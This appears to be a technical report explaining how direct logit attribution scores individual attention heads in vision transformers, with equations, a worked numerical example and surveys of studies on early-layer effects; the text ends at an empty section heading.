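# Direct logit attribution of early attention heads in vision transformers

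## Vision transformers, attention heads and direct effects

Direct logit attribution scores each part of a transformer by what it adds to the model's output. Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models and many image models. Each part of a transformer adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a running sum, and the model computes its answer from the final total. A researcher can therefore put one part's vector alone through the model's last step and see how far it raises or lowers the score for an answer such as "tabby cat". This report concerns attention heads, the parts that carry information from one region of an image to another. The method is less informative for heads near the start of the network, because many later parts also process what those heads add, and the attribution score leaves that influence out.

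### One image, from patches to a running sum

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which applies the transformer design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. Given a colour photograph of a cat, 224 pixels on each side, the model cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which form a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (256 pixels in three colours), and a learned matrix turns them into a vector of the network's working width, which also happens to be 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three original sizes. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid, so that a patch of fur at the top left differs from the same fur at the bottom right.

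The model adds a class token to the 196 vectors. This extra vector starts with the same learned value for every image, and the network's layers add information about the image to it. These 197 vectors are the model's tokens.

The tokens pass through 12 layers in ViT-Base, 24 in ViT-Large and 32 in ViT-Huge. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Before each step, layer normalization rescales the token's numbers to a standard range. Each step then computes an update and adds it to the token rather than overwriting it.

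Only attention moves information between patches. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trained a very small ViT on 100 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and classified each image from the average of its patch tokens. The model reached 78.2% accuracy with attention. With the attention blocks removed, so that each patch contributed to the average independently, it still reached 69.2%. A model that classifies from the class token could not classify images without attention, because no information about the photograph would reach that token.

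The attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in ViT-Base and 16 in the larger models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break the work of one head into stages. They wrote about language models, but the operation is the same:

1. For each receiving token, the head computes a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on. The weights sum to one.
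2. From each source token it computes a short "value" vector, 64 numbers long in ViT-Base.
3. It averages the value vectors using the weights.
4. A further matrix expands that average to full width, and the head adds the result to the receiving token.

Researchers say that a head "reads" in the second stage and "writes" in the fourth. The attention weights determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head extracts and how it is represented in the output. In most language models, a token cannot draw on later tokens. Joseph points out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that a standard ViT has no such restriction, so every patch can draw on every other from the first layer onward. Joseph found that first-layer heads in one ViT had geometric attention patterns, and named some of these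 heads the Corner Head, the Edges Head and the Modulus Head.

Textbooks usually describe the heads' outputs as being joined end to end and then multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. A researcher can therefore isolate and examine each head's contribution to the sum.

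The running sum at each token is the residual stream. After the last layer its value is

$$z^{\text{final}} = z^{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{layers, heads}} a^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\text{layers}} m^{\ell}$$

where $a^{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $\ell$ added at that token and $m^{\ell}$ is what the layer's MLP added. A vector that a head adds in layer 0 is still a term in the sum at the end, though a later component can add its negative and cancel it. The equation is exact as bookkeeping. It does not make the terms independent of one another: the layer 9 heads computed their additions from a stream that already contained the layer 0 additions, and with a different layer 0 they would have added something else.

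### Three kinds of output

How the model uses the final sum depends on its training. Three designs matter for the evidence on early heads. They differ in their readout position, which is the token or tokens from which the model computes its output.

A supervised classifier, trained on labelled images, normalizes the final class token and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per class (1,000 for the usual ImageNet task). Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treat each row as a prototype of its class. The product of the token with the "tabby cat" row is the logit for tabby cat, a raw score that the model then converts into a probability. Some vision transformers, including one of the seven that Vilas and colleagues examined, average the patch tokens instead of using a class token.

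CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It uses one network for images and another for texts. Each network ends in a linear projection into a shared space, and training pushes the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify the cat photograph, a user encodes a phrase such as "an image of a tabby cat" for every candidate class and picks the phrase whose vector is closest in angle to the image vector. The encoded phrases serve the same function as the rows of a supervised classifier's matrix. Each phrase's score is its cosine similarity to the image vector, multiplied by a learned constant. In the ViT versions of CLIP, the image vector comes from the class token.

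To train BEiT, Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) first used a separate, already trained network to translate each image into a 14 by 14 grid of visual codes from a codebook of 8,192. They then masked about 40% of the patches with a learned placeholder vector and trained the transformer to predict the missing codes. At each masked patch, the model produces 8,192 logits, one per code. Because the logits can be read at the masked patch itself, Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, could score individual heads on how BEiT completes a partly hidden shape.

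A single logit is not very informative, since a component may raise the scores for all cat and dog classes alike. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, which is the score for one class minus the score for a rival class.

The readout position also determines which of a head's additions can affect the output directly. A head in ViT-Base adds a vector to each of the 197 tokens, but a class-token model computes its output from only one of them. The additions to the other 196 can affect the output only if a later head moves them to the class token. With an averaged readout, the additions at every patch token have a small direct effect, and in BEiT only those at the masked patches have one.

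### Direct, indirect and total effects

A head in layer 1 might respond to edges. Where the outline of an ear crosses a patch, the head would add a vector representing a slanted edge to that patch's token. In layer 9, another head might combine edge information from several patches with signs of fur and whiskers, then add a vector to the class token that strongly increases the "cat" logit. The early head would have helped produce this result, but how much credit it receives depends on which effect a researcher measures.

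The example is invented, but its division of labour is realistic. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports human labels for about 6,600 features that sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's internal state into separately active components) extracted from the residual streams of three ViTs. In the supervised model, early-layer features mostly represented colours, lines and other local patterns, and objects became more common in later layers. One layer 0 feature responded to L-shaped corners only when the corner fell neatly inside a single patch. A layer 5 feature responded to the foreheads of various animals. These features describe the residual stream as a whole, so they show what content is present at each depth but don't identify which head wrote it.

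McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give formal definitions of the three effects, again for language models. Each compares the normal run with a run in which the researcher has altered something:

- **Total effect:** replace the head's output and let every later layer respond. The change in the output is the total effect.
- **Direct effect:** replace the head's output, but hold every other component at the value it had in the normal run. Only the head's own term in the final sum changes.
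- **Indirect effect:** leave the head's own term alone, and give the later components the values they take when the head's output has changed.

*Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads in language models, describes a simple way to measure a head's direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the residual stream at the end of the model and adding a replacement. Replacing the output with the head's average output over many images is common and is called mean ablation.

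Suppose the intact model scores "cat" 5 points above "dog". If we replace the edge head's output everywhere and let the rest of the network respond, the margin falls to 2, so the head's total effect is 3 points. If we make the same replacement but hold the later components at their original values, the margin falls only to 4.9. The direct effect is therefore 0.1 points, and the other 2.9 pass through later heads and MLPs. In a class-token model, that 0.1 comes entirely from what the head adds to the class token, because the edge vectors on the patches have a direct effect of exactly zero.

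A head's direct and indirect effects add up to its total effect as long as the final normalization stays fixed. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) shows that the output matrix acts on the sum of the head's vector and everything the later layers computed from it. Because the matrix is linear, the logits split into one term for each. The two effects can have opposite signs, so a head with a sizeable direct effect may have a total effect near zero.

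Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect, which may be a small share of the total effect for early components. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts and found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Vision transformers have the same additive structure, so a similar pattern is likely but not guaranteed, since image models differ from language models in training, readout and how attention works.

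### Origins in language models

The method grew out of the "logit lens", a simpler technique that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, multiplies its last internal state by a matrix to get scores for some 50,000 words and word fragments. The post applied the same matrix to the states of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. In the middle layers the results were often sensible guesses at the next word, and they drew closer to the final answer layer by layer. The first few layers sometimes gave shallow guesses and sometimes nonsense. Part of the post's explanation was that each layer only adds to a running sum, so there is little reason for the coordinates in which the network stores information to change.

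Reading early states through the output matrix works less well for some models than for others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that on one prompt to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer, gave interpretable results earlier. So an early state that looks like noise through the output matrix may still hold usable information in another form. This objection does not apply in quite the same way to direct effects, because the model does apply its output matrix to the final sum, which includes the early terms. But a small direct effect does not show that an early head's output holds no usable information.

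The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream at a given depth. Decoding what a single head adds requires separating its contribution from the rest, as Elhage and colleagues did in December 2021. They studied toy language models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and expanded the network's equations to write the logits as a sum over paths from input to output. One path runs straight from the input to the output matrix, others pass through a single head, and others pass through a head in each layer. A head's direct effect corresponds to the path from that head straight to the output. Its indirect effect corresponds to the paths that pass through later components, and a network of 12 or 24 layers with MLPs has far too many of these to list.

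Vilas and colleagues applied the projection method to ViT classifiers in 2023 and knew of no earlier attempt. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) wrote CLIP's image vector as a sum of direct contributions from individual heads and tokens, and stated that they were setting indirect effects aside. Joseph's software library Prisma later offered direct logit attribution for vision transformers as a standard tool.

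### What counts as early

Studies of these models do not agree on which layers count as early. The early head that Arnold and Gröbner single out in BEiT is in the first layer. They call it L0H9 (layer 0, head 9) because they count both layers and heads from zero. Gandelsman and colleagues call every attention layer before the last four early, which covers 20 of the 24 layers in ViT-L and 28 of the 32 in ViT-H. Vilas and colleagues write of "early blocks" without fixing a boundary. They number blocks from one, so their block 11 is layer 10 in Arnold and Gröbner's notation.

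A head in layer 15 of ViT-L thus counts as early under one usage, even though it is well past the middle of the network. A result about "early layers" in CLIP may rest largely on such heads, and it need not hold for a head whose input is little more than raw patches. In the sections below, "early" means roughly the first third of the network unless stated otherwise, which means layers 0 to 3 in a 12-layer model and layers 0 to 7 in a 24-layer model.

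## How a head's direct contribution is calculated

To score a head on the cat photograph, a researcher runs the model once, records some of its internal values and combines them, mostly by matrix multiplication. A result of 0.15 means that the vector the head added to the residual stream raised the score for "cat" by 0.15 points relative to the score for "dog". The final normalization needs more care because it divides by a quantity that depends on every component. Published calculations also differ in how they assign biases, the constants that a network adds regardless of the input.

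### From attention weights to the residual stream

Take a model that classifies from its class token, and one head in one layer. Let $z_i$ be the state of token $i$ as it enters the layer, and $\alpha_i$ the weight with which the class token draws on it. The layer normalizes $z_i$, and the head turns the result into a value vector $v_i = W_V\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i) + b_V$, where LN stands for layer normalization, $W_V$ is the head's value matrix and $b_V$ its value bias. The head then adds this vector at the class token:

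$$a = W_O \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

$W_O$ is the head's slice of the layer's output matrix. In ViT-Base, it turns the head's weighted sum, which has 64 numbers, into a vector of 768 numbers, the size of the class token. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, describe the same operation in a form closer to program code. They put the head's 64 numbers in their usual places among the layer's 768, fill the other places with zeros, and multiply by the whole output matrix. The result is identical because the zeros remove the other heads' columns.

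In practice, the 64 numbers are hard to obtain. The slides *Head-CRP*, on methods for scoring heads in vision transformers, point out that the attention code in timm, a widely used library of image models, returns only the merged output of all the heads. The workaround in the slides is to replay each layer by hand and store the head outputs before the matrix merges them. One pass through the model then supplies the data for every head, whereas switching off heads one at a time takes 73 passes for a ViT-Small, which has 72 heads.

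Some vision transformers rescale $a$ before adding it. To make very deep image models easier to train, *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) introduced LayerScale, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. These numbers started at 0.1 in networks of up to 18 layers, 0.00001 for 24 layers and 0.000001 for deeper ones, so that each layer at first added almost nothing. In a trained 36-layer network, the additions were on average 20% as long as the stream they joined. Because the rescaling is linear, a researcher can build it into $W_O$ by multiplying each row by its LayerScale number. Leaving it out gives the wrong score, possibly with the wrong sign, because different coordinates have different factors.

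This step can apply to some models in a family and not to others. Bao and colleagues trained the main version of BEiT without LayerScale and added it in an improved variant, so anyone scoring a BEiT head has to check which version the weights come from.

In the pre-norm design, which Basile and colleagues describe, each attention step or MLP normalizes its own copy of the stream, so the head's vector stays unchanged in the sum. The original transformer normalized the stream after every addition, so an early head's vector would shrink or grow at each later layer. *DecompX* (2023), a method for transformers with that older design, has to carry the split into components through each normalization. In a pre-norm vision transformer, an early head's vector passes through only the final normalization before reaching the output matrix.

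### The final normalization

Layer normalization turns the final sum $x$ into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the coordinates of $x$, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors called the gain and the bias. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. (Real implementations add a tiny constant inside $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

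The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a researcher can centre each component separately, by subtracting the average of its own coordinates, and the centred components add up to the centred whole. The gain multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, so it can also be applied to each component separately. The bias $\beta$ is the same for every image and is not part of any head's contribution.

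The standard deviation can't be split into a contribution from each component, because it depends on the squares of the summed coordinates. Two components that point the same way make it larger, and two that oppose each other make it smaller. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that a programmer can fold the centring, the gain and the bias into the neighbouring matrices once, but the model has to carry out the division again for each input.

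The usual solution is to divide every component by the value of $\sigma$ from the actual run. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a widely used step in direct logit attribution and notes that it makes normalization linear without changing the computed result. *DecompX* uses the same split, subtracting each piece's own average and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole.

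What remains is the projection. If $d$ is the classifier's "cat" row minus its "dog" row, the head's contribution to the logit difference is

$$s = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; d \cdot \bigl(\gamma \odot (a - \bar{a})\bigr)$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average of the coordinates of $a$. For a single logit, $d$ is one row instead of a difference. The contributions of the initial token, all heads and all MLPs, plus the fixed terms from the biases, add up exactly to the model's own logit difference. This gives a simple test of the code, since any gap beyond rounding error means that a step is missing.

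### Other ways to handle the additive term

Gandelsman and colleagues treat the division the same way but handle the average differently. They rewrite the normalization as a multiplication by $\gamma/\sigma$ followed by the subtraction of one vector, $\mu\gamma/\sigma - \beta$. They fold the multiplication into CLIP's projection matrix and divide the subtracted vector equally among all the attention terms, one for each combination of layer, head and source token. In a ViT-L, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, each head receives 1/384 of the vector, regardless of the head's output. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) also divides the average equally among contributions.

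Both conventions give the correct total, but they can give a single head different scores. Suppose a component adds 1 to every coordinate of the stream. Normalization subtracts this again, so the component cannot affect the output, and separate centring gives it a score of zero. The equal split can give it a score well above zero, which is offset by small errors of the opposite sign across all the other components. The conventions agree when the coordinates of $\gamma \odot d$ sum to zero, and differ only slightly when the sum is close to zero. The difference hardly matters for a head with a large score, but it can matter for early heads, because their scores may be no larger than the share of the average that the equal split assigns to them.

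Some published formulas have no normalization term. Arnold and Gröbner's formula for BEiT projects a head's output directly onto the difference between the codes for black and white, and it also has no LayerScale term. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), who score the heads of a text classifier that detects malicious prompts, project onto the difference between two class vectors and state that they are setting normalization aside. Omitting $\sigma$ alone multiplies all the scores for one image by the same positive number, which preserves their signs and the ranking of the heads but leaves scores from different images on different scales. Omitting the gain is more serious, because $\gamma$ changes the relative weight of the coordinates and can turn a small positive score into a negative one. This omission is harmless only if the gain is uniform or the implementation has already folded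 it into the output matrix.

### The second scale in CLIP

CLIP adds one more division, because its scores are cosine similarities. If $P$ is the projection matrix that follows the final normalization, $t$ the text vector for "tabby cat", scaled to length 1, and $M$ the complete image vector, a head's contribution to the similarity is

$$s_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{t \cdot P\bigl(\gamma \odot (a - \bar{a})/\sigma\bigr)}{\lVert M \rVert}$$

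CLIP multiplies this value by its learned constant to get the logit. To compare "cat" with "dog", a researcher replaces $t$ with the difference between the two text vectors.

Like $\sigma$, the length $\lVert M \rVert$ depends on the whole sum and can't be split among the heads, so the calculation has to hold it at its observed value. It is the same for every candidate text, so it never changes which class wins on a given image. It does affect comparisons between images, because the same head vector contributes less to the logits when the image vector is longer. Gandelsman and colleagues score a head by its inner product with a text vector, without dividing by the image vector's length. These scores are sufficient for ranking descriptions of one head on one image, but they are not yet parts of CLIP's logits.

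### A worked example

An example with four coordinates shows the whole calculation. Let the gain be 1 and the bias 0 in every coordinate, and let the "cat" row minus the "dog" row be (1, −1, 0, 0). A component's score is then the first coordinate of its output minus the second, divided by $\sigma$. The network has one early head, one MLP and one late head, each of which adds its output to an initial class token.

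| Component | Vector at the class token | First number minus second | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial token | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Early head | (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.4) | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| MLP | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1) | −0.3 | −0.15 |
| Late head | (2, −2, 0.5, −0.5) | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 2 |

The coordinates of the sum average zero, and each is 2 away from zero, so the standard deviation is 2. Each component's coordinates also average zero, so centring doesn't change them. The normalized sum is (1, −1, 1, −1), which puts "cat" 2 points above "dog", and the four contributions add up to the same 2 points.

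In the table, the early head contributes 0.15, or 7.5% of the logit difference, and the MLP cancels it. The 0.15 excludes the early head's effect on the late head, which computed its vector from a stream that already contained the early head's output. Suppose that without the early head, the late head would have contributed only 0.5. With the scale and the MLP held fixed, the logit difference would then be 0 − 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35. Removing the early head would therefore lower the logit difference by 1.65, with 0.15 lost directly and 1.5 through the late head.

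The table correctly lists 2 points under the late head, but it does not show that 1.5 of them depended on the early head. Treating the final normalization more carefully could not reveal this, because the dependence arose earlier in the network.

### What changes if the scale can move

Holding $\sigma$ fixed makes the contributions add up, but it ignores the change in $\sigma$ that removing a vector causes. Baroni and colleagues define the direct effect more strictly. They subtract the component from the final sum, normalize the remainder with its own standard deviation, and compare the logits before and after. They do not recompute later heads or MLPs, so this is still a direct effect.

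In the example, removing the early head's vector from the final sum leaves (1.8, −1.9, 1.7, −1.6), with a standard deviation of about 1.75. The logit difference rises from 2 to 3.7 divided by 1.75, or about 2.11. The early head's direct effect is therefore about −0.11 by the strict measure, while its score with the scale held fixed was +0.15. The head's vector favours "cat", but it also lengthens the final vector in the third and fourth coordinates, which have no bearing on cats and dogs, and dividing by the larger $\sigma$ shrinks the other components' contributions. This effect is clearer for the initial token, which has a score of zero even though removing it from the final sum would raise the logit difference by 0.53. The strict effects of the four components total about 1.22, so they no longer add up to the logit difference of 2.

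A first-order approximation shows when the two measures diverge. If $x$ is the centred final sum and $L$ the logit difference it produces, then removing $a$ from the sum lowers the difference by approximately

$$s - L\,\frac{x \cdot a}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

The fraction is the component's share of the squared length of the final vector. For the early head it is 2/16, so the estimate is 0.15 − 2 × 0.125 = −0.10, close to the exact value. The first term usually dominates for heads with large scores, but the second can be larger when a head has a small score and supplies a fair part of the vector's length. Many early heads may be like this.

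Baroni and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each. They scored every head on the logit of the correct next token. Scores with the scale held fixed differed from strict direct effects by 49% of the average size of those effects. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to use a constant in place of each standard deviation. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Small, the gap was exactly zero, which confirms that dividing by the standard deviation was its only source.

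*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reported a more reassuring result for individual MLP neurons, whose projection scores and measured direct effects differed mainly in magnitude. These neurons were in layer 10 of a 12-layer model and were chosen for their strong effects, so the result is probably weak evidence about components with scores near zero. Both studies used language models, and the average gap may be larger or smaller in a vision transformer.

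Holding $\sigma$ at its observed value gives a component's part of the logit difference that the model actually produced. Recomputing $\sigma$ gives the change in that difference if the component's vector were missing at the last step. A study that reports a tiny direct effect for an early head should state which measure it used, because even the sign may depend on it.

### Splitting a head's score by source token

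A head's output is a weighted sum over source tokens, and every later step in the calculation is linear once the scale is fixed. The score therefore splits further. Source token $i$ contributes

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; d \cdot \bigl(\gamma \odot (a_i - \bar{a}_i)\bigr), \qquad a_i = \alpha_i W_O v_i$$

and the $s_i$ add up to the head's score. In the cat photograph, most of a head's 0.15 might come from two patches along the edge of an ear. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits head scores in the same way to find which words in a sentence a language model's head draws on.

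Gandelsman and colleagues arrange these terms in a three-way array by layer, head and source token. Adding over tokens gives one vector per head, and adding over layers and heads gives one per image location. They used the location totals as a heatmap for a class name and thresholded it to separate the object from its background. On an ImageNet segmentation test, this method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six other explanation methods.

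The segmentation result is good evidence that source tokens keep much of their original location. But Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that such a split is over tokens at the component's input, not patches of the image. By layer 20, the token at the ear may hold information that earlier heads moved there from the whiskers. In layer 0, however, each patch token contains only its own pixels and its position embedding, so a first-layer head's split maps directly onto image patches.

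A head's contribution can be split further in the first layer. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) divides that layer's normalized input into a part from the token's content, a part from its position and a constant bias. For an image patch, this would separate the effect of its pixels from the effect of its place in the grid. The paper calls the split approximate because both parts affect the standard deviation used to normalize them. It leaves deeper layers to future work, since their input already mixes the outputs of many components.

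These splits treat the attention weights as fixed and measure only how much of the contribution came from each position, so they don't show what would happen if a patch were different. The weights sum to one, so a more striking object elsewhere in the photograph can reduce the weight on the ear even if the ear itself doesn't change.

### Which token the output comes from

So far, $a$ has meant the vector that the head adds at the class token. In a class-token model, only this vector has a direct effect. Even if the early head in the example added (20, −10, 30, −40) at every patch, a hundred times its class-token vector, its direct effect would still be 0.15.

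CaiT, an image transformer that Touvron and colleagues designed, is an extreme case. Its class token joins the patch tokens only for the last few layers, typically two, where it gathers information from patch tokens that no longer change. All the heads before that point write only to patch tokens, so each has a direct effect of exactly zero on every image. Yet all the class token's information about the image comes from patch tokens that those heads helped to build, so the classifier relies entirely on its early layers. The best CaiT model classified 86.5% of ImageNet images correctly.

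If a model with an averaged readout normalizes the patch tokens first and then averages them, the head's score is

$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sigma_p}\; d \cdot \bigl(\gamma \odot (a_p - \bar{a}_p)\bigr)$$

where $a_p$ is the vector the head adds at patch $p$, $\sigma_p$ is that patch's own standard deviation and $N$ is the number of patches. If the model averages first and normalizes afterwards, a single $\sigma$ applies to the averaged token. Suppose the example's early head wrote its vector to patches with a standard deviation of 2. Writing it to one patch out of 196 would contribute less than 0.001, and writing it to all of them would contribute the full 0.15. An averaged readout thus favours heads that add a similar vector all over the image, while a head that marks one small detail gets almost no direct score.

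In BEiT, each masked patch has its own standard deviation and its own set of scores. A masked patch enters layer 0 as the placeholder vector plus a position embedding, with no pixels from the image. Any image information that a first-layer head adds there must come from the visible patches, so even a first-layer head can add evidence about the surrounding shape directly where the model predicts the missing patch. This makes early direct effects more likely in BEiT than in CaiT. When BEiT is used as an image classifier, Bao and colleagues average the final patch vectors, so the same head's direct contribution has to be calculated differently.

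Balasubramanian and colleagues mention a less common readout, in which the final representation averages the class token over several layers. This gives early heads more direct weight, because a vector from the first layer is present in the class token at all those depths, whereas a vector from the last layer is present only once. To cover such readouts, their program works backwards from the output through the model's recorded operations, dividing the result of each linear step among its inputs and stopping at each nonlinear step. For direct contributions, it also cuts the record at the input of each attention step and MLP. Without that cut, it could in principle return terms for one component acting through another, which the researchers leave for future work.

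### Constant and varying contributions

A head that adds the same vector to every photograph can have a high score without responding to anything in the image. To separate the two, a researcher averages the head's output over many images, calls the result $a_{\text{avg}}$, and writes

$$a = a_{\text{avg}} + (a - a_{\text{avg}})$$

Each part has its own score. Suppose the average vector of the early head in the example is worth 0.12 points towards "cat", at the same scale. The head scores 0.15 on the cat photograph, so only 0.03 points reflect the content of this photograph. On a picture of a dog, the head might score 0.10, which still favours "cat" although the varying part now favours "dog". A question about why the model chose "cat" for this image usually concerns the varying part. Mean ablation removes that part and leaves the average.

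Some of the constant part comes from biases. The head's value bias $b_V$ belongs to that head alone. Because the attention weights sum to one, it always adds $W_O b_V$ to the output, wherever the head attends. Most models also have an output bias, a vector that the attention step adds once per layer after combining its heads. Basile and colleagues, like Balasubramanian and colleagues, divide it equally among the heads. This keeps the sum correct but credits each head with something it didn't compute. If the output bias of a ViT-Base layer adds 0.24 points towards "cat", each of the 12 heads receives 0.02, including any that added nothing. Listing the output bias separately avoids this. The final normalization's bias $\beta$ and any bias in the classifier, such as the one that BEiT adds to each code's logit, are also best listed separately.

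Subtracting $a_{\text{avg}}$ makes most of these choices irrelevant, since a constant vector drops out however it is assigned. The order of operations matters a little, because $\sigma$ differs between images. The constant vector has to be removed before the division by $\sigma$, or its effect on the score will vary too. The equal split of the average $\mu$ in the convention of Gandelsman and colleagues also varies between images, so subtracting averages doesn't remove all of it.

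The part of an early head's output that varies between images tends to be simple. Basile and colleagues collected head outputs from the ViT-Large versions of several model families on 80,000 ImageNet images and found the directions along which each head's output varied most. A single direction accounted for about half of the variance in the early layers, compared with about a tenth in the late layers. Projecting one direction onto the classifier gives a fixed pattern of scores over all 1,000 classes, and the image determines only the pattern's strength and sign. To the extent that one direction dominates, an early head's direct effect can shift the balance between two broad groups of classes, but it cannot raise the score for tabby cats on one photograph and for fire engines on the next unless the pattern gives those classes scores of opposite sign.

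## Decoding the layers of image classifiers without intervening

The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. Vilas and colleagues were the first to use this approach to study image classifiers systematically. Their main method runs the model once without changing it. It measures how well a token at each layer matches the correct class, but does not show what later layers do with that token.

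The study compared seven models. Three were standard ViTs: ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the 24-layer ViT-L/16, where the last number is the patch width in pixels. The other four were a ViT fine-tuned on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, one pre-trained on better labels, one with an extra module that aligns tokens at every depth with the classes, and one that averages its patch tokens. The study used five images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet in which annotators have outlined the objects.

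If $E$ is the output matrix and $x$ a token's hidden state, $Ex$ gives one logit per class. From these logits they computed a score called identifiability:

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

where $k$ is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one and $|C|$ is the number of classes. A score of 1 means that the correct class comes first. If 50 of 1,000 classes outscore "tabby cat" on the cat photograph, the score is 0.95. The class token as it enters layer 0 is the same for every image and produces one fixed ranking, so its average score over evenly represented classes is about 0.5.

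Mean identifiability rose with depth in all seven models, and it varied more among patch tokens than among class tokens. Tokens on the object matched the correct class earlier than tokens on the background, though both scored highly in deep layers. After the last block, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32, 67.0% in ViT-B/16 and 72.6% in ViT-L/16. These three models predict from the class token alone, so many of their patch tokens matched the correct class without directly affecting the prediction. In the model that averages its patch tokens to make its prediction, the share was only 52.1%.

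One of their tests did alter the network. When they stopped the patch tokens of ViT-B/32 from attending to one another, the share of patch tokens with the correct class ranked first fell from 60.7% to 0.12%. Cutting the patch tokens off from the class token left this share unchanged. Patch tokens therefore need attention to other patches to build up class information, but this single figure for the whole network does not show how much early heads contribute.

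### Weak updates from early attention layers

To see which steps build up the class information, Vilas and colleagues treated each attention step and each MLP as a separate layer and measured its class similarity change rate. This is the share of tokens whose logit for the correct class is higher at the layer's output than at its input. The rate doesn't depend on the size of the increase, so a rise of 0.01 on 40 patches counts for more than a rise of 5 on one.

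The formula leaves unclear whether the layer's "output" includes the running sum. If it does, the input cancels out of the comparison, and a token counts whenever the layer's own vector has a positive dot product with the row for the correct class, so the test checks the sign of an unnormalized direct score. If it does not, the test compares the layer's vector alone with everything the token had accumulated before that layer.

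In every model, attention layers scored above chance in at least part of the network, generally with higher rates for the class token. MLPs mostly scored below chance, apart from a peak near the second-to-last block in the models with a class token. Vilas and colleagues also examined the rows of each layer's output matrix, which are the directions in which the layer can write. For each token, they checked whether any of the five most active rows favoured the correct class. In early blocks, this happened more often for attention layers than for MLPs. They conclude that attention layers make weaker class updates than MLPs, but make them earlier and on more tokens.

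They then compared the top class in the residual stream after each block with the top class in the attention output, the MLP output and the stream before the block. In early blocks, it mostly matched none of the three. This can happen because the updates add up. Suppose all classes start with equal scores, attention adds 1.0 to "fox" and 0.9 to "cat", and the MLP adds 1.0 to "bus" and 0.9 to "cat". "Cat" now leads, having gained 1.8, though it was the top class in neither update. Looking only at an early component's top class would therefore miss its contribution to the score for "cat".

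These findings concern layers and tokens, and the study did not score individual heads by direct logit attribution. It did include a head-by-head method that decodes the class token after a given attention step and uses gradients to estimate how the result would change if a head gave more weight to a certain patch. This measures the head's possible influence on the class token at that depth, not its contribution to the final logits.

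At the class token, however, decoding a layer is exactly linked to direct attribution. The stream after layer 3 is the sum of the initial token and everything the heads and MLPs of layers 0 to 3 added. Suppose its margin for "cat" over "dog" is 0.3 before normalization. If the standard deviation at that depth is 0.5, decoding with the usual normalization gives a margin of 0.6. If the standard deviation at the end of the network is 2, the same vectors contribute only 0.15 to the final margin, ignoring fixed bias terms. Early decoding can therefore exaggerate the combined direct effect of early components, and a rank-based score such as identifiability removes the scale altogether. Early decoding also gives only the components' total effect, in which two heads with large opposite scores may cancel.

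### From layers to single heads

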